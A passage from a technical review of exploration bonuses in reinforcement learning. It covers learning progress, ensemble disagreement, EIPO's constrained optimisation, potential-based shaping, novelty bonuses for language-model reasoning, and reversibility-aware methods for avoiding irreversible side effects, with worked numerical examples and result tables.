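Another approach rewards the agent for getting better at prediction, which removes the need to estimate the noise. Mavor-Parker and colleagues credit Jürgen Schmidhuber with proposing in 1991 that agents should seek errors that shrink over time. *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, from September 2025, turns this idea into a method called learning progress monitoring (LPM).

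LPM retrains its prediction model at regular intervals. A separate error model learns how large the errors of the previous version were for a given observation and action. After each step, the bonus is

$$r_{\text{bonus}} = \underbrace{g(o,a)}_{\text{expected log error, previous version}} - \underbrace{\log(\text{error})}_{\text{current version}}$$

If retraining cuts the error on the lamp from 0.2 to 0.02, the bonus for flicking it is log 10, or about 2.3. Once further retraining no longer helps, the bonus is zero. The television's error is 0.25 before and after retraining, so the bonus for pressing the remote is zero from the beginning. Because of the logarithm, a later fall in the lamp's error from 0.02 to 0.002 would earn another 2.3, so the bonus can reward improving a forecast that is already very good. In a place the agent has never visited, even the sign of the bonus depends on what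 the error model happens to predict.

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* proves that, under simplifying assumptions about the noise, the bonus is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain, and that the two reach zero together. This rules out a lasting bonus for pure noise. The proof doesn't quite support the paper's claim that the bonus is a monotone indicator of information gain, because a lower bound allows a larger bonus to go with a smaller gain.

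In a simple test with handwritten digits, a 0 was always followed by the same 0, and a 1 was followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. The LPM bonus fell to zero for both transitions within about 150 training steps. The subtraction method took about 400 steps and gave the two transitions different bonuses until then, so an agent using it would have temporarily preferred one of them. In a three-room 3D maze, LPM visited the most states both when one wall showed random pixels and when standing idle replaced the view with a random photograph. Without noise, a rival method did slightly better.

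The clearest view of the trade-off comes from MountainCar, a task about driving an underpowered car up a hill. In the noisy version, one additional control could freeze the car and show random numbers in place of its position and speed. The figures are the share of 100 position-and-speed cells that each agent visited, averaged over five runs:

| Bonus | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress (LPM) | 76.5% | 67.0% |
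| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| ICM | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Error minus predicted noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |

Noise reduced LPM's exploration the least, but without noise LPM explored less than ICM and ensemble disagreement. In the noisy version, its lead over ensemble disagreement was small compared with the standard deviation across its own runs, which was 14.6 points. The subtraction method from 2021 did badly in both versions.

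On Montezuma's Revenge, LPM got substantial reward within 20 million steps, while RND needed about 50 million. LPM's bonus had been shrinking as the agent ran out of things to learn, but it jumped when the agent reached a new part of the game at around 20 million steps.

### Paying for disagreement

Ensemble disagreement, the runner-up in the noisy MountainCar test, trains several prediction networks on the same data from different random starting points. The bonus is the spread of their predictions. The predictions differ for an unopened door, but for the two-digit television they should all converge to 0.5. This prediction is wrong every time, but the bonus still goes to zero because every network makes the same one.

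*CIG* (Joseph, Fechner and colleagues, May 2026) starts from this idea and corrects a different flaw. Its agent plans inside a learned simulation, imagining 15 steps at a time. An older method, Plan2Explore (2020), scores each imagined step by disagreement alone, so a plan that returns to the same unfamiliar corner at every step collects the full bonus each time. But the information gain of a whole plan doesn't add up this way, because seeing the corner again reveals little.

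Conditional information gain (CIG) approximates this by subtracting whatever the earlier steps of the plan would already have revealed:

$$r_t = \log\big(K_{tt} + \nu - \mathbf{k}_t^\top \tilde K^{-1}\mathbf{k}_t\big)$$

K_tt is the disagreement at step t, and ν is an estimate of the noise. The vector **k**_t measures how closely the disagreement at step t matches that at each earlier step, and the matrix K̃ contains the same comparisons among the earlier steps, with ν added on the diagonal. For example, suppose a plan has two steps, each with a disagreement of 4, and ν = 1. If the steps probe unrelated gaps in the robot's knowledge, the bonus for each is log 5, or about 1.6. If they probe the same gap, the bonus for the second is only log(5 − 4²/5) = log 1.8, or about 0.6.

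Joseph and colleagues built distractors that closely resemble the remote control. In two MiniGrid tasks, the "drop" action randomly recoloured the visible floor, and in a third it recoloured an orb. The agent controlled when the colours changed but not which ones appeared. It trained without task reward, and the researchers counted how often it still solved the task. With the distractor present, agents using RND, ICM, E3B and two other bonuses almost stopped succeeding. Only CIG and Plan2Explore continued to succeed regularly, and CIG did so more often on all three tasks.

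The failures of ICM and E3B fit the earlier worry that an embedding trained to identify actions will also encode random changes those actions trigger.

The resistance to noise comes from the ensemble, which Plan2Explore already had. CIG adds a way to avoid repetition, which often helped even without noise. In the MiniGrid task with seven rooms, CIG solved the ordinary version about ten times as often as Plan2Explore. Joseph and colleagues somewhat overstate the case when they describe both methods as immune to the distractor by construction. The five networks agree about randomness only after enough data. In a maze for a simulated four-legged robot, with walls that changed colour on command, the distractor reduced Plan2Explore's coverage, while CIG kept nearly all of its own. On a button puzzle whose centre button recoloured the robot arm, a combination of E3B and Plan2Explore beat CIG, and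 the researchers have no clear explanation.

### An alarm that may never ring

All of these experiments involve agents that were still learning. In October 2026, Viteri and colleagues asked what a perfectly trained agent would do if it cared only about its bonus. They devised a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. When the machine starts, the agent makes a permanent choice:

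- *Inspect.* The first observation reveals whether the alarm will ever ring. After that, the display stays off.
- *Play.* The display stays on but never reveals the answer. The agent chooses which digit appears by pressing buttons, and each digit comes in one of two random colours.

In both modes, every other observation shows whether the alarm is ringing at that moment. The agent knows from the start how the display works, so it learns nothing from playing with the display.

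Viteri and colleagues compare the two policies by asking whether the records collected under one are enough to imitate the records the other would have collected. By this test, inspecting is strictly better exploration than playing. An agent that inspected can imitate the display by tossing coins for the colours, and can copy the alarm observations from its own record. An agent that played can't imitate the answer at startup. However long the alarm has been silent, it may still ring later or may never ring, and a guess is wrong half the time. If an agent inspects with probability s, its worst-case error is (1 − s)/2, and waiting longer never reduces it.

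Several well-known bonuses nevertheless favour play:

| Bonus | Play | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-count bonus, total over 100 steps | At least 24 | At most 22 |
| Surprise, at each display step after startup | 1 bit | 0 |
| Empowerment, long-run average per step | 0.5 bits | 0 |

The count-based bonus for an observation is 1/√(N + 1), where N is the number of times its label, one of four, has occurred before. After inspection, nearly every observation is the same "off" signal, so the bonus shrinks quickly. An active display spreads observations over more labels, so each label occurs less often and its bonus stays larger. Viteri and colleagues prove that every best policy plays if the bonus is summed over at least 64 steps.

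Prediction bonuses measure surprise as −log₂ q, where q is the probability that the agent had assigned to what it saw. The choice at startup doesn't itself affect the bonus, because both modes begin with four equally likely observations, each giving two bits of surprise. After that, an agent that is playing gets one bit from the random colour at every display step, for ever. The proof covers every discount factor below 1, so making the agent give more weight to future rewards doesn't help. Using −q as the bonus gives the same result.

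*Empowerment* is the amount of influence that an agent's actions can have on what it observes later. For a plan of n actions a₁, …, aₙ and a final observation o, it is

$$\max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(a_1,\dots,a_n;\,o), \qquad I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

where H is entropy and p ranges over all ways of choosing the plan at random. In other words, it is the number of bits that the agent could send to its own sensor by acting. Beside a working lamp switch the robot can send at least one bit, since it can decide whether the lamp will be on or off. In the alarm environment, an active display lets the agent choose between two digits, which is one bit at every display step. An agent that has inspected can influence nothing, so a bonus for empowerment tells it to play in order to keep a control that has no use.

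### Bonuses that choose to inspect

Information gain correctly favours inspection here. The agent initially assigns a probability of one half to an alarm that never rings, so the answer at startup immediately gives a bonus of one bit, while the display gives none. The Brier bonus, which rewards the sum of squared changes in the agent's beliefs, also favours inspection.

This result depends on how the agent adds up the bonus. Viteri and colleagues prove that both bonuses favour inspection over any finite number of steps and with any discount factor below 1. All policies tie over unlimited time without discounting. An agent that inspects gains one bit at startup and on average one more by watching for the alarm, while an agent that plays gains the same total later, all of it by watching.

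The tie disappears if only finitely many worlds are possible and the agent gives each of them nonzero probability, because a policy that explores strictly better then always has a higher undiscounted total of either bonus. This theorem doesn't cover the alarm because the alarm has infinitely many possible delays. Viteri and colleagues extend the result to some infinite sets of worlds under further conditions.

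Rewarding changes in belief isn't enough by itself, because some measures of change favour learning less. Suppose there are sixteen equally likely worlds, which differ in four hidden bits. One option reveals all four bits at once, and another reveals three of them one at a time and never the fourth. A bonus equal to the total absolute change in the probabilities gives 1.875 for the first option. It gives 1 for each bit revealed by the second, or 3 altogether, so the agent prefers the second option even though it learns less. Information gain gives 4 bits for the first option and 3 for the second, and the Brier bonus also favours the first.

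A bonus that rewards better compression of past observations, a relative of learning progress, can fail in a similar way. In another example, one button reveals a hidden fact about the world and the other shows a random digit that the machine draws once. After the agent's first press, the machine repeats that result forever. Both records are equally regular, so if the compressor has no information about which button is which, the agent can earn as much from the useless digit as from the fact. Viteri and colleagues prove that, for at least one way of wiring the buttons, a policy that starts with the useless button earns the highest possible total. A filter for unpredictable content wouldn't remove the digit, because it never changes once drawn and is easy to learn.

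They also construct a score that rewards every strict improvement in exploration, whatever the set of possible worlds. They define it by listing the experiments an agent could have run, measuring how badly the agent's records imitate each one, and subtracting a weighted sum of the errors from 1. But they prove that no general procedure can compute such a score for every policy, even in an example with only two worlds. Some situations make complete exploration impossible. If the agent's first action reveals one of two hidden bits and makes the other impossible to learn, even a perfect score can only help it choose which bit to learn.

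The practical evidence for the new score is thin so far. In a small planning study, a simplified version beat the Brier bonus on 18 of 22 sets of worlds, lost on two and tied on two. An earlier benchmark produced no wins over the Brier bonus.

### Distracted learners and distracted optima

The noisy maze and the alarm show different problems. PPO with RND wasted time in the noisy room during 300,000 training steps. Its bonus should shrink as its predictor trains on the random numbers, so longer training or a smaller weight on the bonus might have fixed this. In the alarm environment, more training makes things worse, because the distracted policy earns the highest bonus and an agent that inspected would score lower on the objective its designer set.

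The alarm result is also limited to exact versions of the bonuses in an environment designed to expose their flaws, with no task reward that could outweigh the display. The choice at startup is permanent. If the agent could inspect first and then play, the bonuses for counts, surprise and empowerment would give it much less reason to skip the answer. Viteri and colleagues don't test LPM or CIG on the alarm. Their favourable results for information gain assume an agent that updates its beliefs perfectly, whereas CIG has to approximate those beliefs with five neural networks.

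### The lamp and the vase

The lamp is a smaller problem for these repairs than it is for RIDE, because the robot stops earning a bonus from the lamp once it can predict what the lamp will do. But the robot still has to learn about everything predictable in the house, relevant to the parcel or not. With information gain, one bit about the panel of eight switches earns the same bonus as one bit about the parcel's location. Learning whether the alarm will ever ring also earns a bonus, even though it may not help with any task.

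The repairs may even encourage the robot to break the vase. Where the shards land is partly random, and a good filter would remove that part of the bonus. But the robot can still learn that a vase breaks when it falls and stays broken. LPM and CIG can both reward it for learning this, and the direct way to learn it is to knock over a vase. By the standard of Viteri and colleagues, a robot that can't predict what would have happened to the vase has explored less completely than one that can. Once the robot predicts the breakage well, it no longer gets a bonus for it, but it gets no penalty either.

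Bastankhah and colleagues got an agent to stay out of one room in the maze by setting the embeddings of all states in that room to the opposite of the goal's embedding. The agent found other routes to the goal, both during and after training. This could protect a room full of vases, but the researchers had to pick the room themselves.

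## EIPO: keeping the bonus from overriding the task

*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) changes how much the bonus counts, whereas the fixes for the noisy TV change what it measures. Its method, extrinsic-intrinsic policy optimisation (EIPO), measures usefulness by the task reward alone. The agent can collect any amount of bonus, provided that it gives up no task reward to do so.

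### Dots in a corridor

Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem in a small grid world where the agent sees only a 5 × 5 patch around itself. A spot at the top of the map gives a task reward of 1 for every step the agent spends there. A corridor along the bottom contains dots that the simulator scatters at random at the start of each episode. The dots do nothing, but they keep producing an RND bonus because their positions change every episode.

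Over five runs, an agent trained on the task reward plus the RND bonus earned less task reward than an agent trained without a bonus. EIPO, using the same bonus, earned more than both. The agent without a bonus earned slightly less than EIPO, possibly because it failed to find the goal in some runs.

In this grid the goal is fairly easy to find, so the bonus mostly slows the agent down. In Montezuma's Revenge, though, an agent without a bonus finds almost nothing. A designer facing a new task usually doesn't know which case applies, so they can't tell how large the bonus weight w should be.

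### Matching the task-only policy

Let J_task(π) be the expected task return of a policy π, and J_sum(π) its expected return from task reward and bonus together. EIPO looks for

$$\max_{\pi} \; J_{\text{sum}}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{\text{task}}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J_{\text{task}}(\pi')$$

Only policies that are as good as possible at the task satisfy the constraint, so the bonus can do no more than choose among them. A Lagrange multiplier α turns the constraint into a price:

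$$\min_{\alpha \ge 0} \; \max_{\pi} \; \Big[ J_{\text{sum}}(\pi) + \alpha \big( J_{\text{task}}(\pi) - \max_{\pi'} J_{\text{task}}(\pi') \big) \Big]$$

For a fixed α, the last term does not depend on π. The exploring policy therefore maximises (1 + α) · r_task + w · r_bonus, which is equivalent to the usual sum with a bonus weight of w/(1 + α), so raising α reduces the bonus's influence.

Nobody knows the best achievable task return in advance, so EIPO trains a second policy on the task reward alone and compares the exploring policy with that. Training alternates between two stages:

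1. The task-only policy acts, and the exploring policy learns from the resulting data to increase the objective above.
2. The exploring policy acts, and the task-only policy learns from that data to earn more task reward.

If the exploring robot stumbles on the parcel, the task-only policy can learn from the recording. Learning from another policy's data works only while the two behave similarly, so EIPO clips the updates, as PPO does. It switches stages when the objective stops improving, and adjusts α each time stage 1 ends:

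$$\alpha \leftarrow \alpha - \beta \big( J_{\text{task}}(\text{exploring}) - J_{\text{task}}(\text{task-only}) \big)$$

Chen and colleagues start α at 0.5 and set β to 0.005. Suppose the task-only robot walks straight to the parcel for a discounted return of 0.60, while the exploring robot lingers at the remote and gets 0.40. Then α becomes 0.5 − 0.005 × (0.40 − 0.60) = 0.501. The actual step is smaller, because the algorithm clips the difference to between −0.05 and 0.05, which gives 0.50025. One such update hardly matters, but the changes add up for as long as the exploring robot lags behind. (In practice EIPO estimates the difference from the task-only policy's data instead of measuring both returns.)

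When the exploring policy earns more task reward than the task-only policy, α falls and the bonus counts for more. This can happen because the task-only policy is still learning. No policy could beat the true best one. In the corridor experiment, α fell for about the first half million steps, levelled off as the agent found the goal, and rose after about a million.

EIPO can do little to control the bonus until one of its policies earns task reward. Before then, both returns are zero, so the constraint appears to hold and the exact update leaves α unchanged. A robot that hasn't found the parcel can keep watching random pictures without earning less task reward than a task-only policy that hasn't found it either. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that EIPO's benefits depend on the quality of the bonus it starts from.

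### Sixty-one Atari games

Chen and colleagues compared methods across many games using the probability of improvement. This is the chance that one method scores higher than another on a randomly chosen game, using one random training run of each and counting ties as half. RND's probability of improvement over the task-only agent was 0.49 (95% interval 0.46 to 0.52), so the bonus did not help on a randomly chosen game. EIPO with the RND bonus had a probability of 0.65 (0.62 to 0.67) against the same agent.

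Averages hide large differences between games, as these mean scores show:

| Game | Task reward only | RND | RND, rescaled task reward | EIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| James Bond | 13,416 | 3,972 | 13,474 | 15,352 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.2 | 2,280 | 2,500 | 2,485 |
| Star Gunner | 21,036 | 16,395 | 16,885 | 50,798 |
| Gopher | 5,544 | 13,036 | 2,860 | 4,929 |

The paper's opening examples are James Bond, where the bonus hurts, and Montezuma's Revenge, where it helps. EIPO does well on both, but so does plain RND once the task rewards are rescaled by how much they vary, a step that EIPO also includes. These two games are therefore weak evidence that the constraint helps, and Star Gunner is much better evidence. EIPO does not always match the better of the two simpler agents. In Gopher, it lost everything that the original RND had gained.

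The comparison on hard exploration is less informative than it looks. Chen and colleagues took the 30 games on which RND beat the task-only agent and divided each score by the task-only score, after subtracting what a random player gets:

| Method | Mean | 95% interval | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| RND | 384.57 | 85.57 to 756.69 | 1.22 |
| RND, rescaled task reward | 427.08 | 86.53 to 851.52 | 1.05 |
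| RND, fading bonus | 383.83 | 84.19 to 753.17 | 1.04 |
| EIPO | 435.56 | 109.45 to 874.88 | 1.13 |

The intervals are very wide because the means depend almost entirely on Montezuma's Revenge. The task-only agent scored 0.2 there, so EIPO's score of 2,485 is roughly 12,400 times as high, which adds about 410 to a mean over 30 games. The original RND is slightly ahead by median. EIPO probably keeps most of the bonus's benefit on hard games, but we can't tell from this table whether it increases that benefit.

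Results with ICM's bonus were less consistent. In Kaboom, the screen flashes bright colours when the agent dies, and ICM gives a large bonus for the flashes. Because dying also loses points, EIPO narrowed the gap to the task-only agent. In Enduro, a racing game, EIPO did poorly because it couldn't turn the bonus off completely. The bonus's effective weight, w/(1 + α), shrinks as α grows but never reaches zero. Chen and colleagues reused the α settings they had chosen for RND, which may also have hurt the results.

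### Fading the bonus on a timetable

A simpler remedy is to shrink w steadily during training. EIPO beat this version of RND with probability 0.59. In most games α rose over time, which is consistent with a fading schedule, but in Carnival it fell, and the score jumped late in training. No fixed schedule suits both patterns. Tuning a constant w separately for each of a handful of games also failed to match EIPO.

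In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a schedule called PIES on Montezuma's Revenge. PIES reduces the RND bonus linearly to zero by the middle of training, so the agent optimises only the task reward in the second half. The agent did well at first, but got rapidly worse as the bonus approached zero and never recovered.

A schedule can also come from a search. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combined three extra rewards in MiniGrid: one for any change in the agent's position, direction or carried object, one for rarely visited states, and one for being close to the goal. Evolutionary algorithms adjusted how the three weights changed during training, and scored each schedule by the task reward of an agent trained with it. Ten training runs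 then tested each winner:

| Schedule | DoorKey | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.668 | 0.871 |
| Three equal, constant weights | 0 | 0 |
| Best evolved schedule | 0.744 | 0.902 |
| Worst evolved schedule | 0.672 | 0.266 |

Constant weights performed very badly even though the design multiplied all three rewards by 0.003. The agent can earn the first of these rewards at every step by turning on the spot, but earns none of it for opening a door. On KeyCorridor, the agent scored nothing in seven of ten runs with the schedules from two of the four search algorithms. The best schedule's lead there is about a third of the standard deviation between runs, which is a small gain given that the search trains an agent from scratch for every candidate.

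### Potential-based shaping

EIPO's constraint protects the task in theory, but the algorithm only approximates it, and Forbes and colleagues point out that it carries no guarantee of leaving the best policy unchanged. Potential-based shaping does, under conditions that are easy to state. It is the form that Liang and colleagues used for TEB, in which a step from s to s′ pays F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Written out, the discounted total over an episode is

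$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big) + \gamma^2\big(\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\big) + \dots$$

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels −γΦ(s₁) in the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and so on. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the potentials are bounded, the first term vanishes as T grows, leaving −Φ(s₀). The robot doesn't choose where it starts, so the extra reward shifts every policy's return by the same amount and their ranking doesn't change.

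Suppose an open door has potential 1, a closed door has potential 0, and γ = 0.99. Opening the door adds 0.99 to the robot's reward and closing it subtracts 1, so the robot can't gain by repeatedly opening and closing it. Leaving the door open subtracts 0.01 per step, and over unlimited time these penalties, once discounted, exactly cancel the 0.99.

Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, recounts the failure that motivated this formula. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for progress, and it learned to ride in circles. The following year, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding a difference in potentials to the reward doesn't change which policies are optimal, and that no other reward for transitions guarantees this in every environment. If episodes end, the potential must usually also be zero in every final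 state. Otherwise the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) rewards the robot for ending in one state rather than another.

The guarantee doesn't cover how fast the agent learns. For simple tabular learning methods, shaping has the same effect as starting the agent with Φ as its estimate of how good each state is, so a poor Φ is just a bad first guess. With neural networks, even adding a constant to Φ can change how well the agent learns, as Bahrpeyma notes, although in theory it doesn't change which policy is best.

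### Bonuses that change during learning

A novelty bonus doesn't fit the formula directly, because it depends on everything the agent has seen so far. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) proposed a conversion called PBIM. The agent receives its bonus during the episode, and at the last step the algorithm subtracts the total, adjusted for discounting. Every policy then has a total bonus of zero, but the bonus still encourages exploration during the episode.

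PBIM worked in small grid worlds but never earned any task reward on Montezuma's Revenge, because the final penalty that cancels a bonus given at the start has to offset the discounting over the whole episode. With γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps, a total discounted bonus of 1 requires a final penalty of 1/0.99⁹⁹⁹, or about 23,000, which is far larger than anything else the network has to learn. Forbes (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, generalised the method so that the algorithm can subtract the bonus earlier. The best delay on Montezuma's Revenge was a single step, and the agent still did worse than with plain RND.

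Action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), the 2025 method of Forbes and colleagues, doesn't take the bonus back. It corrects the bonus only where it would change the ranking of actions. The agent keeps separate estimates for the task and the bonus: V is the return it expects from the current state, and Q is the return it expects if it takes a particular action first. If an action is worse than average for the task (Q_task < V_task), ADOPS adds to the bonus F the correction

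$$\min\big(0,\; V_{\text{task}} - Q_{\text{task}} + V_{\text{bonus}} - \gamma V_{\text{bonus}}(s') - F - \epsilon\big)$$

where ε is a tiny positive number. Suppose the robot expects a task return of 0.60, or 0.55 if it presses the remote first. It expects a future bonus of 2 both before and after the press, and the press itself pays 0.5. The correction is 0.05 + 2 − 1.98 − 0.5 − ε = −0.43 − ε, which leaves a bonus of just under 0.07. Pressing the remote is now worth slightly less than 2.60 in total, while the robot's current behaviour is worth 2.60. For actions that are at least as good as average for the task, a matching rule raises the bonus if necessary, so that a lack of bonus never makes them look worse.

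The proof assumes accurate estimates and a learning algorithm that doesn't settle on a policy when changing one action would clearly improve it. Early estimates are poor, so the most successful version phases the correction in gradually. That version beat plain RND on Montezuma's Revenge over 20 runs each (p = 0.038). As with EIPO, the correction can't suppress a distraction until the agent has found some task reward, because before then no action looks worse than another.

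Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, let the potential depend on the agent's whole history h instead of its current state:

$$F = \gamma \phi(h_t) - \phi(h_{t-1})$$

A Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process models learning as a decision problem in which the agent's knowledge is part of the state. In this setting, information has value only if it helps the agent earn more task reward later. Watching random pictures adds to the agent's history but has no value.

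Lidayan and colleagues prove that, when training searches for a whole learning algorithm, the bonus never changes which algorithm is best if and only if it has this form. They prove a weaker result for an ordinary agent. If φ is bounded and never decreases during training, then for any small ε there is a point after which the best policy for the combined reward is within ε of the best for the task. This is because such a φ can eventually rise by at most ε more, so no policy can gain more than ε from it after that.

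One of their experiments has 100 levers, one of which gives a reward of 10. With φ set to the number of different levers tried, the agent explored more and still settled on the right lever. A bonus for varied recent choices made it keep alternating between the right lever and others. In Mountain Car, the agent loses 1 point per step until the car reaches the flag on the hill. A direct bonus for distance from the bottom of the valley taught it to avoid the flag and keep collecting the bonus. Using that distance as an ordinary potential removed the harm but didn't speed up learning, perhaps because the car has to roll back down to gain momentum and is penalized each time. Using a smoothed version of the greatest distance reached so far, which never falls, got the car to the flag sooner.

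They also suggest splitting a prediction-error bonus into two safe parts. The first uses a fixed model's error as a potential on states. The second uses the learning model's best accuracy so far on a fixed test set as a potential on history. Pressing the remote could not raise that accuracy indefinitely, so the bonus wouldn't keep the robot pressing it.

### Novelty bonuses for language models

Training a language model to reason has the same shortage of rewards. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains that usually only the final answer earns a reward, and most exploration comes from randomness in choosing each token. A self-contained maths problem has no noisy television, because the next state is just the text so far plus the chosen token, but the model can still produce endless new text that doesn't help.

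Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, first tried embedding each chain of reasoning, sorting the embeddings into cells and counting how many fell in each. Most answers landed in the same or neighbouring cells, so the counts didn't distinguish different lines of reasoning. Their method instead rewards answers to which the model assigns low probability, measured by the average of −log p over the tokens. They warn that an unlimited bonus could reward surprising but bad answers, so they cap it at a fraction of the task reward and shrink its weight during training.

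If the bonus is capped at a third of the reward's absolute value, a correct answer worth 1 can earn at most 1.33. A wrong answer worth 0 earns no bonus. A wrong answer worth −1 can rise to −0.67 if it is surprising enough, which Dai and colleagues describe as penalising confident mistakes more heavily. The bonus therefore also rewards variation among wrong answers, though never enough to make one attractive in itself. Dai and colleagues report a gain of about 3 points on AIME, a mathematics competition, and find that the bonus reduces how far a model's confidence drifts from its accuracy.

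*Count Counts* uses random coin flips to estimate how often a piece of text has occurred. Each time the text occurs, the algorithm draws a new random list of +1s and −1s, and a network learns to predict the list from the text. After n occurrences, the best prediction is the average of the n lists, whose mean squared entry is about 1/n, so the size of the prediction gives an estimate of the count. The method adds up these mean squares along the answer, then takes the square root of the total. An answer of 100 new tokens therefore gets a bonus of 10 before scaling. Taking the square root for each token before adding would give 100 and encourage needlessly long answers.

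The filters in *Count Counts* are direct evidence that novelty can be useless here. They keep only the highest bonuses in each answer, and only where those fall on runs of neighbouring tokens. They also discard novelty that someone has judged irrelevant, such as Python code in a maths answer when the model can't run it. With these filters, the method improved results on mathematics and database queries. A bonus doesn't always bring such gains. In the document-search experiment described earlier, the model without a variety bonus improved more.

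*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses a prediction error like RND's as a penalty rather than a bonus, to penalize unfamiliar answers when choosing among several finished ones. A learned scoring model is least reliable on answers unlike those it has seen, so a high score for an unfamiliar answer may be a mistake. The paper's results suggest that this penalty works for language models, although earlier studies disagreed about how well such errors detect unfamiliar inputs.

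### When the task reward ignores the vase

Suppose two routes to the parcel each take fifty steps, and one knocks over the vase. Both earn the same task return of 0.60, so both satisfy EIPO's constraint exactly. The choice between them then depends on the bonus, which is higher for the route that breaks the vase if the agent still finds broken vases novel. Potential-based shaping leaves the two routes tied, as with TEB.

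If going through the vase saves one step, the constraint makes things worse. The best task return is then 0.61, and a robot that walks around the vase falls short of it, so the multiplier rises until the exploring policy goes through the vase too. Preventing this requires a separate limit on harm.

The guarantees also concern the policy at the end of training, and by then the robot may already have broken the vase.

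## Turf and Sokoban: steering exploration away from what cannot be undone

A robot can undo some changes, such as switching on a lamp, but not others, such as breaking a vase. When nobody has listed what it must not damage, the chance of returning to the earlier state can be used to decide which actions to avoid. Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, trained a network to estimate this chance from recorded experience. They used the estimates both to penalise and to block actions that were unlikely to be reversible.

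### The degree of reversibility

Suppose an agent in state s takes action a. The degree of reversibility is the probability that it ever gets back to s if it tries as well as it can:

$$\phi(s,a) = \sup_\pi \; P_\pi\big(s_{t+k} = s \text{ for some } k \ge 1 \;\big|\; s_t = s,\, a_t = a\big)$$

The action is reversible if φ = 1 and irreversible if φ = 0. In a deterministic environment, φ is always one or the other. If the robot has one attempt at gluing the vase and succeeds 30% of the time, breaking the vase has φ = 0.3. A variant, φ_K, counts only returns to the original state within K steps. Another, φ_π, uses the agent's current policy π instead of the best possible one.

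Computing φ directly means searching for a way back from every state, and the agent has no model of the world to search in.

### Guessing which observation came first

Grinsztajn and colleagues replace the search with a network trained to guess which of two shuffled observations from the same recording came first. The recording contains the right order, so nobody has to label anything. *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Ferret, 2021) gives the example of a glass and a rubber ball falling off a table. The glass is always whole before it is in pieces. The ball bounces back, so "high" and "low" occur in both orders, and the network can do no better than chance.

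Let ψ(s, s′) be the probability that s′ comes after s in a randomly chosen pair of the two. The estimate of reversibility, called the empirical reversibility, is the chance of finding the old state after the new one:

$$\bar\phi_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\psi_\pi(s', s)\big] \;\ge\; \frac{\phi_\pi(s,a)}{2}$$

The inequality is the paper's main theorem. If the estimate is 0.05, the agent undoes the action at most 10% of the time under its current policy.

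A world with two states shows how the estimate behaves:

| Case | True φ_π | Lower bound | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vase breaks and stays broken | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| In one episode out of five, the robot mends the vase perfectly and the episode ends | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.17 |
| The robot keeps flicking the lamp on and off | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the middle row, five episodes contain five pairs in the order "whole, broken" and one in the order "broken, whole", so the estimate is 1/6. The lamp's estimate is 0.5 even though the robot always undoes the flick, so thresholds on this scale must be below 0.5.

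If nothing can undo an action, the old state never follows the new one, so a perfect estimator gives exactly zero. Its only mistakes would be false alarms about actions that can be undone. For example, if a robot always walks from the hall to the kitchen and never back, the estimate for that step would be zero even though the robot could easily undo it. A real network can also miss damage, for example if a broken vase is out of view.

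Grinsztajn and colleagues rely on varied behaviour to limit the false alarms. They prove that if the policy takes every action with probability at least ρ, an action that the agent can undo in K steps gets an estimate of at least ρ^K/2. This guarantee is very weak when undoing an action takes many steps. In one of their puzzle examples, undoing a push takes at least 17 moves. For an agent choosing among four moves at random, the bound is about 3 × 10⁻¹¹, which is too small to distinguish from zero with any realistic amount of data, so the network has to generalise from easier cases.

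*Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019) describes an earlier method that learns a potential that rises when something irreversible happens, and penalises the agent when it rises. Grinsztajn and colleagues object that this method learns from random behaviour, which may never reach the interesting parts of a task. Their own method can learn alongside the agent, but several of their main results also use recordings of a random policy.

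### A penalty or a veto

*Reversibility-aware exploration (RAE)* subtracts a penalty from the reward when the network predicts with high confidence that the new observation could only come after the old one. In one experiment, the penalty was 0.1 · ψ(s, s′) whenever the network's output ψ(s, s′) exceeded 0.8, so an irreversible step reduced the reward by between 0.08 and 0.1.

In the earlier parcel example, going through the vase saves one step out of fifty and raises the return by about 0.006. A penalty of 0.1 halfway along the route lowers the return by about 0.08, so the robot walks around the vase. If the parcel were worth 20 instead of 1, the saved step would add 0.12 to the return, and the robot would break the vase. An exploration bonus for the unfamiliar shards could also outweigh the penalty. Grinsztajn and colleagues didn't test RAE together with a novelty bonus.

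*Reversibility-aware control (RAC)* rejects any action whose estimated reversibility is below a threshold β and samples from the policy again until an action passes. It has to do this before the next observation exists, so a second network learns to predict the first network's estimate from only the current observation and the action. RAC rejects actions below the threshold however large their reward, and if every action is below it, the agent has no permitted action.

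### Spoiled grass

Turf is a 10 × 10 grid with a lawn, a stone path and a goal. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. An episode lasts at most 120 steps. Stepping on the grass permanently turns it brown, a side effect like breaking the vase.

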